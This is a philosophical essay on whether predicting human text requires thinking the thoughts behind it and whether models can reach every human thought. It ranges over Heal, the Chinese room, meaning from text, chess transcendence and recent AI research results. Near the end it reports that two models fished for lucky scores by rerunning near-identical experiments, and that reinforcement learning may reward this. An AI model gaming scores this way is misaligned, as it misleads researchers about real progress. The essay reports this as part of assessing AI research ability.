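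The choice between the two labels may matter less than it seems. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, imagines someone who carries a spare heart and tests it to predict how other people's hearts will behave. By the usual definition of unconscious knowledge, this person has a theory of hearts, because each feature of the spare heart functions as one statement in that theory. If a network contained something that led from beliefs about bank rates to the right conclusions about them, the network would be doing the reasoning under either label.

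### Heal's argument

Jane Heal used the dispute to argue for something close to premise 4, though about people. Her argument concerns how someone predicts what a person will think next from what that person thinks now. Its steps are roughly as follows.

1. What people conclude depends on the content of their beliefs and on whatever else they know that is relevant.
2. General truths about minds, such as that people act on their beliefs and desires, don't settle what follows from any particular set of beliefs.
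3. A theory that did settle it would have to cover every subject people think about, and specify which background facts matter in each case. Attempts to write down even part of such a theory have run into severe difficulties, and it is hard to believe that every child learns one.
4. So anyone who wants to predict such a conclusion has to take up the same thoughts and work out where they lead.

Two of her critics, Stich and Nichols, give the simplest example in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (1997). They suppose that one of them wants to predict what the other will get when he adds 123, 456 and 789. The obvious method is to add the numbers himself, get 1,368, and predict that the other will get the same. Knowing a lot of psychology wouldn't help someone who couldn't add.

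Heal compares predicting other people with asking "what if?". Someone who wonders what would happen if bank rates rose uses the same understanding of economics as someone who believes they have risen. Predicting a colleague who holds that belief also requires other things, such as the concept of belief, but it uses the same understanding of economics.

She limits the argument to usual and central cases, and to how ordinary people think about each other's thoughts in everyday life. She treats it as a further question whether anyone could do this in some other way, as a language model might. She also suspects only that no *humanly knowable* theory could deliver these predictions, and a network with hundreds of billions of parameters can store far more than a person can learn.

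Even so, the first three steps don't depend on the predictor being human. People can reach an unlimited number of conclusions, but every network has limited capacity, so it can't store them all in a table, just as it can't store every context. Where people's conclusions are too varied to store, a network that predicts them well must have some general way of working them out.

### Predicting beliefs that make no sense to the predictor

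Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, reply with the story of Jack, an atheist who knows nothing about his acquaintance Pam's New Age religion. Jack hears that, according to Pam, something has "prigilated" Sam's karma to his "nsisim", and a hostile "bekong" is trying to undermine Sam's "Clear". Does Pam also believe that Sam will lose his Clear? Jack has no idea. He then learns four more of her beliefs:

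- When this happens to someone's karma, they are no longer "karmafied".
- A "kong" never "debinates" anyone who isn't karmafied.
- For people in Sam's group, only their own kong can debinate them.
- A hostile bekong always succeeds against a person whom nobody debinates.

Jack can now work out that Pam expects Sam to lose his Clear. He has predicted her conclusion although words like "Clear" mean nothing to him, and Nichols and Stich stress that he can't think her thoughts at all. Heal answered that Jack still shares the logical form of Pam's thoughts, because he understands words such as "only" and "never".

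Nichols and Stich therefore add a second believer, Cam, whose sect uses two logical symbols that Jack doesn't know, pronounced "blip" and "blap". Jack hears that when members have believed something of the form "p blip q" for more than three days, they also come to believe "blap q". He can apply this rule without understanding any part of Cam's sentences. Nichols and Stich accept that in daily life people constantly predict others by thinking about the same subject themselves, and would be lost if they couldn't, but they consider this too obvious for anyone to have denied.

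Jack succeeds only because someone gave him exactly the beliefs that the conclusion follows from. Nobody could finish a similar list for the woman's letter, which would have to cover what the salary would buy, how illnesses like her mother's progress, and what brothers forgive. If Jack learned how Pam's kongs affect the weather, her health and her money, he might eventually predict her on any topic. By then he would know so much about how she uses the word "kong" that it would be odd to insist the word meant nothing to him.

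But even in the short version of the story, Jack draws the right consequences without having the content in mind, and premise 4 requires both. Anyone who defends the premise for language models therefore needs a separate reason to think that a model's words have content.

### The detective and the physics professor

A well-known example of a prediction that seems to require thought comes from Sutskever's public conversation with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, the day after GPT-4 launched in March 2023 (NVIDIA, *AI Opener*, 2023). Sutskever described a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and says "the criminal's name is", and the model has to predict the next word. Sutskever argued that as a model gets better at predicting such words, it understands the text better.

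Part of this prediction doesn't require the clues. With eight equally likely suspects, the loss on the name is 3 bits. A reader of many such novels knows that the culprit is seldom the man the police arrest in chapter two and is often someone helpful whom nobody suspects. If these patterns narrow the suspects to two, the loss falls to 1 bit. Only that last bit requires the clues, such as evidence that just one of the two could have known that the dog was away. Even then, the novel must be new to the model, because reviews and summaries of a famous novel reveal the culprit.

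The detective's conclusion fits Heal's argument well. It follows from facts in the text, and each novel combines such facts differently, so nobody could list the combinations in advance. A model that reliably removed the last bit of uncertainty in new novels would have to connect the dog, the key and the train times in much the way the detective does.

The other example is from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a student interviews a physics professor, who considers a question in silence and then answers. Predicting the answer means predicting how the professor will understand the question, what they know and how they will apply it. The page concludes that an AI that can predict an answer that has never appeared before must be able to reason about physics at least as well as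 the professor.

Suppose the student asks how a pendulum clock would run on a moon with one ninth of the earth's gravity. The time a pendulum takes to swing is inversely proportional to the square root of gravity's strength, so each swing would take three times as long. The professor says, "It would run slow, by a factor of three." A model could predict "slow" from a vague memory that pendulum clocks run slow in weak gravity, but it could not predict "three" by recalling the answer for our own moon, which is about 2.4.

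However, a model that gave "three" and "nine" equal probability, because it hadn't determined whether to take the square root, would have a loss of only 1 bit. So low loss on one answer is weak evidence that the model has done the physics. A better test is whether its predictions change correctly when the question changes. The factor should be four with one sixteenth of the earth's gravity, and a watch driven by a spring should show almost no change. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits predicted positions almost perfectly but failed tests of this sort on the force of gravity.

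The phrase "at least as well as the professor" is also too strong if it means reasoning the way the professor does. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* points out that a programmer who works out in her head what a program will print doesn't go through the machine instructions that a computer would execute. A network might likewise get to "three" by steps that no physicist would take. This is consistent with Premise 4, which is about the thought and not how it is reached. But sometimes the thought is itself a series of steps, and predicting the next line of the professor's derivation, rather than just the answer, requires following the derivation.

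### Being tired or in love

Much of what appears in a text reflects the writer's state rather than any reasoning. A tired correspondent writes shorter sentences, makes more typing errors and soon says goodnight. A man in love with Anna brings her up whatever the subject. A predictor can learn such patterns without being tired or in love, just as the lodger learned the landlady's.

Heal accepts this limit. She holds that people can simulate only steps where one thought makes sense of the next. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who knows that a friend wants sushi and believes a certain restaurant delivers it can predict a phone call by thinking the matter through. But predicting how a drug will affect the friend's mood requires information about the drug.

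People, too, seem able to recognise a feeling in more than one way. Patients with Huntington's disease often have trouble feeling disgust and recognising it in other people's faces, which suggests that feeling disgust helps people recognise the expression. Yet these patients can still use what they know about disgust to infer from other visual cues that someone is disgusted.

People sometimes fail to predict even their own mental states. In an experiment described by Stich and Nichols, people looked at a mug, imagined owning it and named the lowest price they would sell it for. When they were then given such a mug, they asked for more than they had predicted. A language model trained on descriptions of this effect could predict the higher price from that knowledge alone, without having any state that resembles attachment to a mug.

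The line between conclusions and mere effects is not sharp, and this is one of Stich and Nichols' main complaints about Heal. They describe two travellers who get stuck in the same traffic and miss their flights, one by 30 minutes and the other by five. When people were asked who would be more upset, 96% chose the traveller who was five minutes late. His reaction is hardly more rational than overvaluing a mug, yet people predict it easily. Stich and Nichols suspect that Heal counts a step as rational whenever people happen to predict it correctly.

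Another way to draw the line for a language model is to ask whether a stored pattern would predict the text as well as reasoning would. Predicting what a man in love writes may take both. A stored pattern is enough to predict that he will mention Anna in every letter. But if she doesn't reply and he decides that the post must have lost his letter, he is reasoning from the assumption that she would have answered. To predict that he will blame the post, a model may have to reason from the same assumption, though it doesn't have to hope for anything.

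### The actress and the flint handaxe

Yudkowsky has warned against inferring that a good predictor of people is like a person. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he imagines an outside mind that knows someone well enough to foresee their mistakes. If this mind acts the part of that person, it will make the same mistakes at the same moments without being equally prone to error itself. He also argues that someone chipping a handaxe can predict how the flint will break without being mostly a thing that behaves like flint, plus a small part that works out which flint to be.

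The handaxe is a poor guide to premise 4, because a flint has no reasoning to follow. The actress is a better one. Suppose her character is about to add 123, 456 and 789 and always forgets to carry from the units to the tens. To say "1,358" on cue, the actress has to do the sum the character's way. She then has the thought "the answer is 1,358" in mind without believing it, and can reason from it, for example about how much change the character will expect in a shop. So the example supports the claim that predicting a thought involves having it, but also shows that the predictor need not share the character's error.

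The warning in nost's post that a base model's answers may not be its best applies here too. The post describes much of language modelling as working out "which capabilities you're not supposed to reveal right now". If a schoolchild's essay gives the wrong date for a battle, a model that gave the right date in the next paragraph would usually be predicting the essay badly.

People tend to assume that others know what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that simulation theorists expect such errors, because a simulator has to keep their own beliefs out of the simulation. The digital twins seem to have failed in the same way when they answered factual questions perfectly on behalf of people who couldn't.

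For premise 4, a foolish continuation is therefore weak evidence that the model can't think anything better, and also weak evidence that it has a better thought its output doesn't show. A model can continue a text with a popular misconception just because it has seen that misconception often. Predicting a mistake requires much of the thinking that would have given the right answer only when the mistake depends on the truth, as 1,358 depends on the rest of the sum.

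### "In order to" or "via"

In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say, or *via* predicting it. He proposed comparing the task of predicting a news story's outcome directly with the task of predicting what a person would write while reasoning step by step about that outcome.

If the forecast is better when the model writes out its steps first, some of the model's ability comes from having learned to copy useful steps of human thinking. Christiano thought such steps lead the model to correct conclusions for the same reasons they lead people to them. He thought the direct method would be better in some respects, because models have learned much about news stories that people don't know, and that written steps would be better in others. A model near the limit of perfect prediction would gain only a little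 extra computation from human steps. But he expected AI to transform the world well before that limit, so experiments are needed to find out which kind of thinking contributes most to a model's ability.

Thinking via prediction supports premise 4 most straightforwardly. If a model predicts an analyst's notes on a strike, and each line follows from the ones before, then it is drawing consequences on the page, in words and in an order that a person would recognise. Thinking in order to predict happens inside the network and can take any form. Yudkowsky expects that form to be alien, because GPT's training task differs from the task of being human. An alien process could still involve thinking about the strikers' demands and reasoning from them, but only research on the network's internal states could show that it does.

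Today's reasoning models don't fit neatly into either category, because they are also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers whether or not a person would have written the steps. If such a model proves a theorem, that is good evidence that a machine can reason, but much weaker evidence that predicting people's reasoning is enough for a machine to reason.

### The Chinese room

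The discussion so far has assumed that a network can have content in mind at all. The philosopher John Searle denied this for every computer program in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions in Chinese. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

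In one story of the kind Searle had in mind, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked in Chinese whether the man ate it, Searle uses the rulebook to produce the Chinese for "no", with no idea that the story is about a hamburger. He argued that a computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either.

The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answered that if he memorised the rulebook and did everything in his head, he would be the whole system and still not understand a word. Supporters of the reply think he would then have a second line of thought in his head that understands Chinese, which he can't access, much as he can't access the workings of his own neurons.

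The picture of a man with a book also makes the process look much simpler than it is. A language model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion additions and multiplications for each token. A person who did one every second would need more than 4,000 years to produce one token. Few people have reliable intuitions about what such a procedure could understand.

Searle's argument applies to any program, however well it predicts and whether it reasons or looks up answers as Block's machine does. He applied it even to a program that copies a brain neuron by neuron, because he thought that brains understand through physical powers that a program alone doesn't have. Anyone who agrees with him must reject premise 4, but the argument gives everyone else no objection to prediction in particular.

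Prediction may have helped form human understanding. According to *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a child learns to add partly by predicting the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". People don't take this to mean that adults are merely predicting when they add.

### Meaning from text alone

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a narrower objection in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), about what a system can learn from text. They define meaning as the relation between a linguistic expression and what the speaker uses it to communicate, which usually involves something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on the expressions cannot learn this relation.

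Bender and Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus, which has never seen a stick or a bear, can't help. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, which gave useless replies.

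A current chatbot gives sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could answer that it still understands no more than the octopus did, and only has more patterns to draw on because people have written a great deal about bears on the internet, while the islanders had never discussed them. If so, the example shows only that the octopus had too little text, and their argument depends on their definition of meaning.

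They argue that a system trained only on Java programs could not learn what the programs do, since it never sees one run. But much published code comes with tests that state what a program should return for a given input. They concede that a learner could in principle get meaning from these tests, provided its developers had built it to recognise and interpret them. Ordinary writing also contains something like tests, as when a novel reports what a character believed and then what happened when the character acted on that belief.

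In "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen question whether a word's connection to the world must come from the speaker's own contact with things. Many philosophers of language have denied that it must since the 1970s. Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because he belonged to a community in which the word is connected to those trees. Likewise, someone whose only information about the mathematician Peano is false can still talk about Peano.

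Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the text on the internet comes from people who were using words to refer to things, such as elms and Peano. They claim only that learning words from these people may be enough for a model to refer to the same things. If ants happened to trace Peano's name in the sand, the marks would not refer to anyone. Whether a model is more like Putnam or the ants could depend on whether it belongs to the community of speakers and uses words as that community does.

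Referring to something also doesn't require understanding it. A person who knows nothing about Peano except his name can refer to him but can't reason about his work. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument therefore adds only reference, which Jack's case left out. If it succeeds, a model's words can be about pendulums because physicists' words are, and its ability to predict "three" gives some reason to think that it can draw consequences about them. Premise 4 requires both reference and the ability to draw consequences. On this view, Jack might also be able to refer to kongs, since he took the word "kong" from people who use it, though that depends on whether kongs exist.

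### Do language models believe anything?

Recent philosophical work often addresses a harder question than premise 4 does. In "Talking About Large Language Models" (2022), Murray Shanahan considers a model that completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". He argues that the user has asked which words are likely to come next, given how words are distributed in public text, and that knowing this is different from knowing who first walked on the Moon. In his view, a bare language model can't check beliefs against the world and change them, as a being with beliefs can. He allows that the case for saying a model has beliefs is stronger when it is part of a larger system that can look things up or act.

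Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein are more favourable in "Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?" (2024). They survey the main philosophical theories of what makes an internal state represent something and argue that language models meet key conditions of each. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether models also have the stable tendencies to act that beliefs and desires require.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go furthest in "Going Whole Hog" (2025). They start from what models visibly do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, rather than how they work inside. Answering a question normally implies knowledge, and knowledge implies belief, so they conclude that models like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. Jack's case makes their starting point the weakest part of the argument, because he answered correctly about Sam's Clear without knowing what a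 Clear is.

Shanahan's objection does little to weaken premise 4, because a thinker can reason from a thought without believing it. A base model may continue a flat-earther's blog as fluently as an astronomer's lecture, and there may be no fact about which of the two it believes. But if it can predict that the flat-earther will expect a distant ship to come into view whole, and that the astronomer will expect to see the mast first, it is drawing different consequences from two contradictory thoughts.

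## Whether every human thought is within reach

If premise 4 is true, a model that can predict both the flat-earther and the astronomer can think what each of them was thinking. Premise 5 is much stronger, because it covers every thought a human could think, including those that nobody has written down. Training on text rewards a model only for predicting what people have written.

### Written and unwritten thoughts

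Suppose a context c makes up a share Q(c) of the training text, and token x follows it with frequency q(x | c). The average loss is then

loss = Σ Q(c) × Σ q(x | c) × (−log₂ p(x | c))

where the first sum runs over contexts and the second over tokens. A context that never occurs has a Q(c) of zero, so it drops out of the sum whatever the model would predict there. Two networks can therefore have exactly the same training loss and behave quite differently on everything that nobody wrote.

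Most thoughts have never been written down. "The beekeeper suspects that her piano is older than the tram" is easy to understand, though probably nobody had a reason to write it before. With 10,000 people, 10,000 relations and 10,000 objects, there are 10¹⁶ sentences in which someone suspects that one object stands in some relation to another. The largest training sets contain tens of trillions of tokens, so they would hold less than 1% of these sentences even if each sentence were a single token.

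An ideal predictor of people, rather than of the text they happened to produce, would have to account for the beekeeper too, because somebody might have written about her. But a very unlikely sentence adds almost nothing to the expected loss, and a thought nobody would ever write down adds nothing. A real model can reach such thoughts only if what it learned from written thoughts generalises to them.

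### Evans's generality constraint

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans gave a reason to expect such generalisation. According to his generality constraint, anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G". For example, someone who can think that the piano is old and that the tram is late can also think that the piano is late. Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as the number seven being late.

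He meant this as a condition for having thoughts at all. If a man could think of his piano as old but couldn't think of anything else as old, he wouldn't have the concept of being old, only a fixed response to his piano. So if a model has the thoughts behind the text it has read, as premise 4 implies, then by the constraint it can also think all their sensible recombinations, including the one about the beekeeper. But the constraint can also count against the argument, because a model that couldn't recombine its concepts wouldn't have the original thoughts either.

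Language models do sometimes fail in ways that look like this. In "The Reversal Curse" (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, for example, but could not name him as her son. However, models have little trouble reversing such a fact when it is in the prompt. The failure therefore seems to be in retrieving what the model has stored, much as people who know the alphabet struggle to recite it backwards.

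The generality constraint covers only concepts that the thinker already has, which seems to leave out new ones such as the concept of a gene. But people often build a new concept by describing it in old terms. Gregor Mendel's readers in 1866 already had the words to understand the idea of something that a pea plant inherits from each parent and that affects the shape of its seeds. Having the words isn't enough to pick out this description among countless useless ones, though, and the constraint doesn't explain how a thinker could do that.

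### Whether every thought can be said

Recombination would cover all human thought only if people can put all of it into words. In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle defended a principle of expressibility, that "whatever can be meant can be said". Jerrold Katz made the stronger claim that every natural language has a sentence to express each human thought. Rothschild (2024) comes close to agreeing in *Language and Thought*, saying that language can express almost any thought, while chess notation can only record games of chess.

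Searle allowed that a language might lack the words for a thought today, as long as its speakers could add them. This makes his principle easier to believe but less useful as support for premise 5, because a model can't learn from sentences that people could write only after adding the missing words.

Some thoughts are easy to say aloud but can't be recovered from the written words. If a woman in a paint shop holds up a sample and says "my kitchen should be this colour", the shop assistant knows exactly what she is thinking, but a transcript doesn't show which colour she means.

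Rothschild thinks language is so useful for reasoning because it leaves things out. In his example, the message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 192 bits, while a 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million. The message is easier to reason from because it contains only what matters to the owner. But a learner given only such messages has to work out everything else, including what the bicycle looked like.

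### Red, mental images and riding a bicycle

The most difficult case for premise 5 is knowing what red looks like. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour from inside a black-and-white room. When she first sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something new. A model trained only on text is like Mary before she sees the tomato, except that its text doesn't include every physical fact about colour.

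Text teaches a model a lot about red. In 2023, Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked language models to rate how similar pairs of colours were, identifying each colour only by a code, and the ratings reproduced the colour wheel. A model can also infer that a red coat will stand out in a green field. Many people who have been blind from birth know these things too.

Whether Mary's discovery refutes premise 5 depends on what she discovers. David Lewis argued that she gains only abilities, such as recognising and imagining red. If so, there is no extra thought for the model to miss. Other philosophers think she gains a new concept of red, which only someone who has seen the colour can have. On that view, Mary's "so this is what red looks like" is a human thought that a model can't get from text alone. Most leading models now train on images as well, but anything they learn about red from images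 doesn't come from predicting text.

Mental images are less of a problem. In a 1971 experiment, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people two drawings of block figures and asked whether they were the same shape. People took roughly a second longer for every 50 to 60 degrees of rotation between the figures, as if they were rotating a picture in their heads. But anyone can list the coordinates of the figures' corners and work out the answer by arithmetic. A quarter turn on flat paper, for example, moves the point (x, y) to (−y, x). In a 2024 study by Lachlan Kay and colleagues, people with aphantasia, who report having no mental images, solved such puzzles more slowly but more accurately than others. They evidently reach the same conclusions without the picture, so a model might too.

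Bodily skill raises a different difficulty. A cyclist who begins to fall to the left steers to the left, and the curve brings the bicycle upright. Michael Polanyi pointed out in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that, for a given lean, the sharpness of the curve must vary inversely with the square of the speed, so a cyclist at half the speed has to turn four times as sharply. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and nobody could learn to ride by reading it. A model can therefore have a thought about cycling that most cyclists lack without having their skill.

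Many philosophers follow Gilbert Ryle in holding that such skill is not knowledge of facts, which would put it outside premise 5. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that it is knowledge of facts. On their view, someone who knows how to ride knows that a particular way of moving is a way to ride, and thinks of that way of moving in a practical manner. If they are right, the cyclist has a thought that a reader of cycling manuals may never have.

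### Thinking without language

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argue in "Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought" (2024) that people do much of their thinking without language. Part of their evidence comes from brain scans. The regions that respond when people read or listen respond little or not at all when the same people do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles or think about what someone else believes.

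People with severe aphasia have lost most of their ability to speak and understand speech because of brain damage. Some can still do sums, play chess and work out what another person wrongly believes. Other people use language fluently but have serious difficulty reasoning.

This is good evidence that thinking is not inner speech, but it doesn't refute expressibility. A chess player with aphasia may see that taking the knight would lose a rook, yet be unable to say so. A commentator could still say it, and chess books contain many such sentences. The evidence does suggest that text often records only someone's conclusion. That makes the thinking behind it harder to recover, as with the woman who spends an evening considering a job offer and then writes one word.

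Infants are a harder case. Rothschild points out that babies and animals can reason about several subjects without words, and that psychologists study how babies reason by tracking where they look and what they reach for. Adults write about what babies seem to expect, but babies can't write, and nobody can check whether an adult's sentence captures a baby's thought exactly.

Rothschild gives language a larger role in machines than Fedorenko and her colleagues give it in people. He argued in 2024 that AI systems could reason across many subjects only if they were trained extensively on language, but he left open how far human thought depends on language.

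### Whether human thought is a ceiling

Some people doubt premise 5 because they think a model trained on human writing can't surpass the writers. They often point out that the internet contains no proofs of theorems that people can't prove, so a model never has to produce such a proof to predict the internet.

Cleo Nardo rejects this because human text records things that people didn't work out themselves. Suppose the training text includes games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. A human may have typed the moves, but a model would predict them better if it could play like Stockfish. Nardo claims only that human authorship doesn't rule this out, not that a language model could learn to do it.

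Sutskever suggests that a model could extrapolate from ordinary people to someone wiser than any of them, without needing superhuman data. New Savanna's *How far can next-token prediction take us?* (2024) raises two objections. The first is that ordinary people contradict each other, so it is unclear how their views could add up to those of one wise person. The second, more serious objection is that a model has only text, which shows how people understand the world, not the world itself.

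The second objection isn't decisive, because people also record things that they can't explain or that don't fit their beliefs. In 1911 Alfred Wegener read a report of matching fossils on both sides of the Atlantic, and he used published observations of this kind to argue that the continents had moved. Most of the people who made those observations thought the continents didn't move. So human writing can contain the evidence for a thought that none of the writers had, though seeing what the evidence showed took someone with Wegener's insight.

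### The chess model that beat its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained only to imitate people can outperform them. They trained small transformers, with 50 million parameters each, to predict the text of chess games, using about a billion games from the website Lichess. They didn't give the models a board or the rules. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500.

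The researchers then had the models play against Stockfish at several reduced strengths. The first two models reached ratings of around 1500. A player rated 1450 should score more than nine points out of ten against one rated 1000, so the first model was far better than anyone it had learned from. The third model did not surpass the players it had learned from.

The result depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how closely a model's choices follow its probabilities. In the usual method, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a position has one good move, which 40% of players choose, and three blunders, each chosen by 20%. At a temperature of 1, a model that predicts these players perfectly plays the good move 40% of the time. At 0.25 it does so 84% of the time, and near zero almost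 always.

Lowering the temperature therefore works like a majority vote. If three players each make a mistake in a different one of three positions, each gets two positions right, but a majority vote gets all three right. Zhang and colleagues prove that, when every expert contributes equally to every position, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 can't do better than the best expert. Most of the improvement in their chess models came from a few positions where a low temperature greatly raised the chance of winning.

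Voting helps only when people make different mistakes. The third model played no better than the players it learned from, who were rated up to 1500. The researchers think this is because the positions they could compare from those players' games had less variety.

This experiment isolates prediction unusually well, because the models had no post-training. But it doesn't show a model having a thought that no human could have. The winning move was typically one that many of the players would have chosen, and thousands of people play better than 1500. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way isn't evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

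Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe two other ways a model can surpass every individual source. They invented a world of fictional people and places, had simulated experts write about it, and trained GPT-2 on the result. Voting worked here as well. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made random mistakes about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts who knew an answer agreed on it and the others did not.

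A model can also benefit when people write mostly about what they know. If lawyers write most of the text about contracts and doctors write most of the text about fevers, a model that predicts what the usual writer on each subject would say will give accurate answers on more subjects than any one of those writers could.

The remaining way comes closest to what premise 5 needs. Suppose one expert knows only who taught a painter, and another knows only where that teacher was born. Neither can say where the painter's teacher was born. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model will be able to answer if combining facts is simpler for it than memorising every answer separately. This is the generality constraint applied to other people's knowledge, and it can produce a thought that nobody in the data had, though anyone who knew both facts could have had it too.

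### A proof that people had not found

Mathematics has much stronger examples of new thoughts. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day.

The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number, the permanent and the determinant. Both use every possible choice of numbers with exactly one from each row and each column, and multiply the numbers in each choice. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the rest. In *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, Gil (2026) calculates a permanent of 450 and a determinant of 0 for the table with rows 1, 2, 3; 4, 5, 6; and 7, 8, 9.

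A table with 30 rows has about 10³² such products, so nobody could calculate them all. The determinant has shortcuts that avoid this, because so much of it cancels out. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut that uses only addition and multiplication. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic's paper proves that the number of operations for n rows is at least

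2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))

for large n, where c is a positive constant and the logarithms are to base 2. The exponent on the right keeps growing with n, so no fixed power of n, such as n¹⁰ or n¹⁰⁰, is ever enough.

张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that an internal research version of Claude found the proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into a form that a computer could check. A Cambridge researcher quoted in the article says the work goes far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. Aaronson's first impression, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), is that both proofs compress the computation in some highly non-trivial way and then finish with diagonalization, which he calls the oldest trick in the book. Georg Cantor used it in 1891 to show that some infinities are larger than others.

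The proof therefore seems to combine a familiar idea with a very unfamiliar one. It refutes the claim that AI systems can only repeat thoughts people have already had. But it doesn't show that they can have thoughts people can't, since mathematicians can study the proof and may come to understand all of it.

OpenAI's October 2026 release solved 372 major open problems, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that these were under 10% of the problems OpenAI had tried. In the same blog's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), co-author Lance Fortnow says he still believes that P versus NP, the most famous problem in his field, needs techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He also admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs at all within five years.

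### An idea that two models did not find

Epoch AI got a less impressive result when it asked two models to invent a better method of post-training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Human researchers had recently published one, called SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access, but each could use 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips.

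GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method, or 35% ignoring how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described some of these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

The score reflects both having an idea and making it work. Two newer models had probably read about SDPO in training but still didn't match it. One of them, Fable 5.1, had the idea that the first two models had missed and started to implement it, but gave up after several disappointing experiments. The test also lacks a human comparison. One team found SDPO, but nobody knows how many capable researchers would have found something as good with the same computing time.

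Feedback may partly explain the difference from mathematics. A computer can check every step of a proof, while a small gain in a training experiment may be due to chance. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) likewise reports that agents have made progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but warns that in much of AI research it is not.

Neither result shows what prediction alone can do, because all of these models had been through post-training. Reinforcement learning may have taught Claude to search for proofs. It may also have encouraged fishing for lucky scores, since it rewards whatever raises a score. A fairer test of premise 5 would use a base model whose training text ended before a discovery. Experimenters could give it the problem and compare the probability it assigns to the idea that worked with the probabilities it assigns to equally well-written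 ideas that failed. Even a model that passed this test might hardly ever come up with such an idea itself.

### Not having a thought and being unable to have it

A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so in a trivial sense it can produce any text, including a proof that P ≠ NP if one exists, but so can someone hitting keys at random. If "can think" meant only this, premise 5 would be true but uninformative.

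Requiring a model to actually produce the thought would be equally wrong. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/100. The chance that it writes the whole sentence is 10⁻⁴⁰, so it will almost certainly never do so. But if a user types the sentence about the beekeeper and asks whether the tram could be the older of the two, the model may correctly answer that her suspicion would then be wrong. That answer would be evidence that the thought was already within the model's reach.

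Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, warn against concluding from poor performance that an ability is missing. Children give irrelevant answers and walk off mid-conversation, but nobody doubts that they have thoughts. The warning applies to the Epoch test, since one failed attempt can't show that an idea was out of reach. It is weaker when a model fails at every attempt, even with every kind of help that would let a person succeed.

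A monk in the year 1200 had no thoughts about genes, but he could have understood them after a few years of teaching. If we count those as thoughts he could have had, it is only fair to allow a model explanations, examples and perhaps further training too. With that help, the beekeeper's suspicion, Mendel's idea and the proof about permanents all seem within a model's reach. But a few years of reading would not have shown the monk a colour he had never seen, and a model that has only text may have the same limit.
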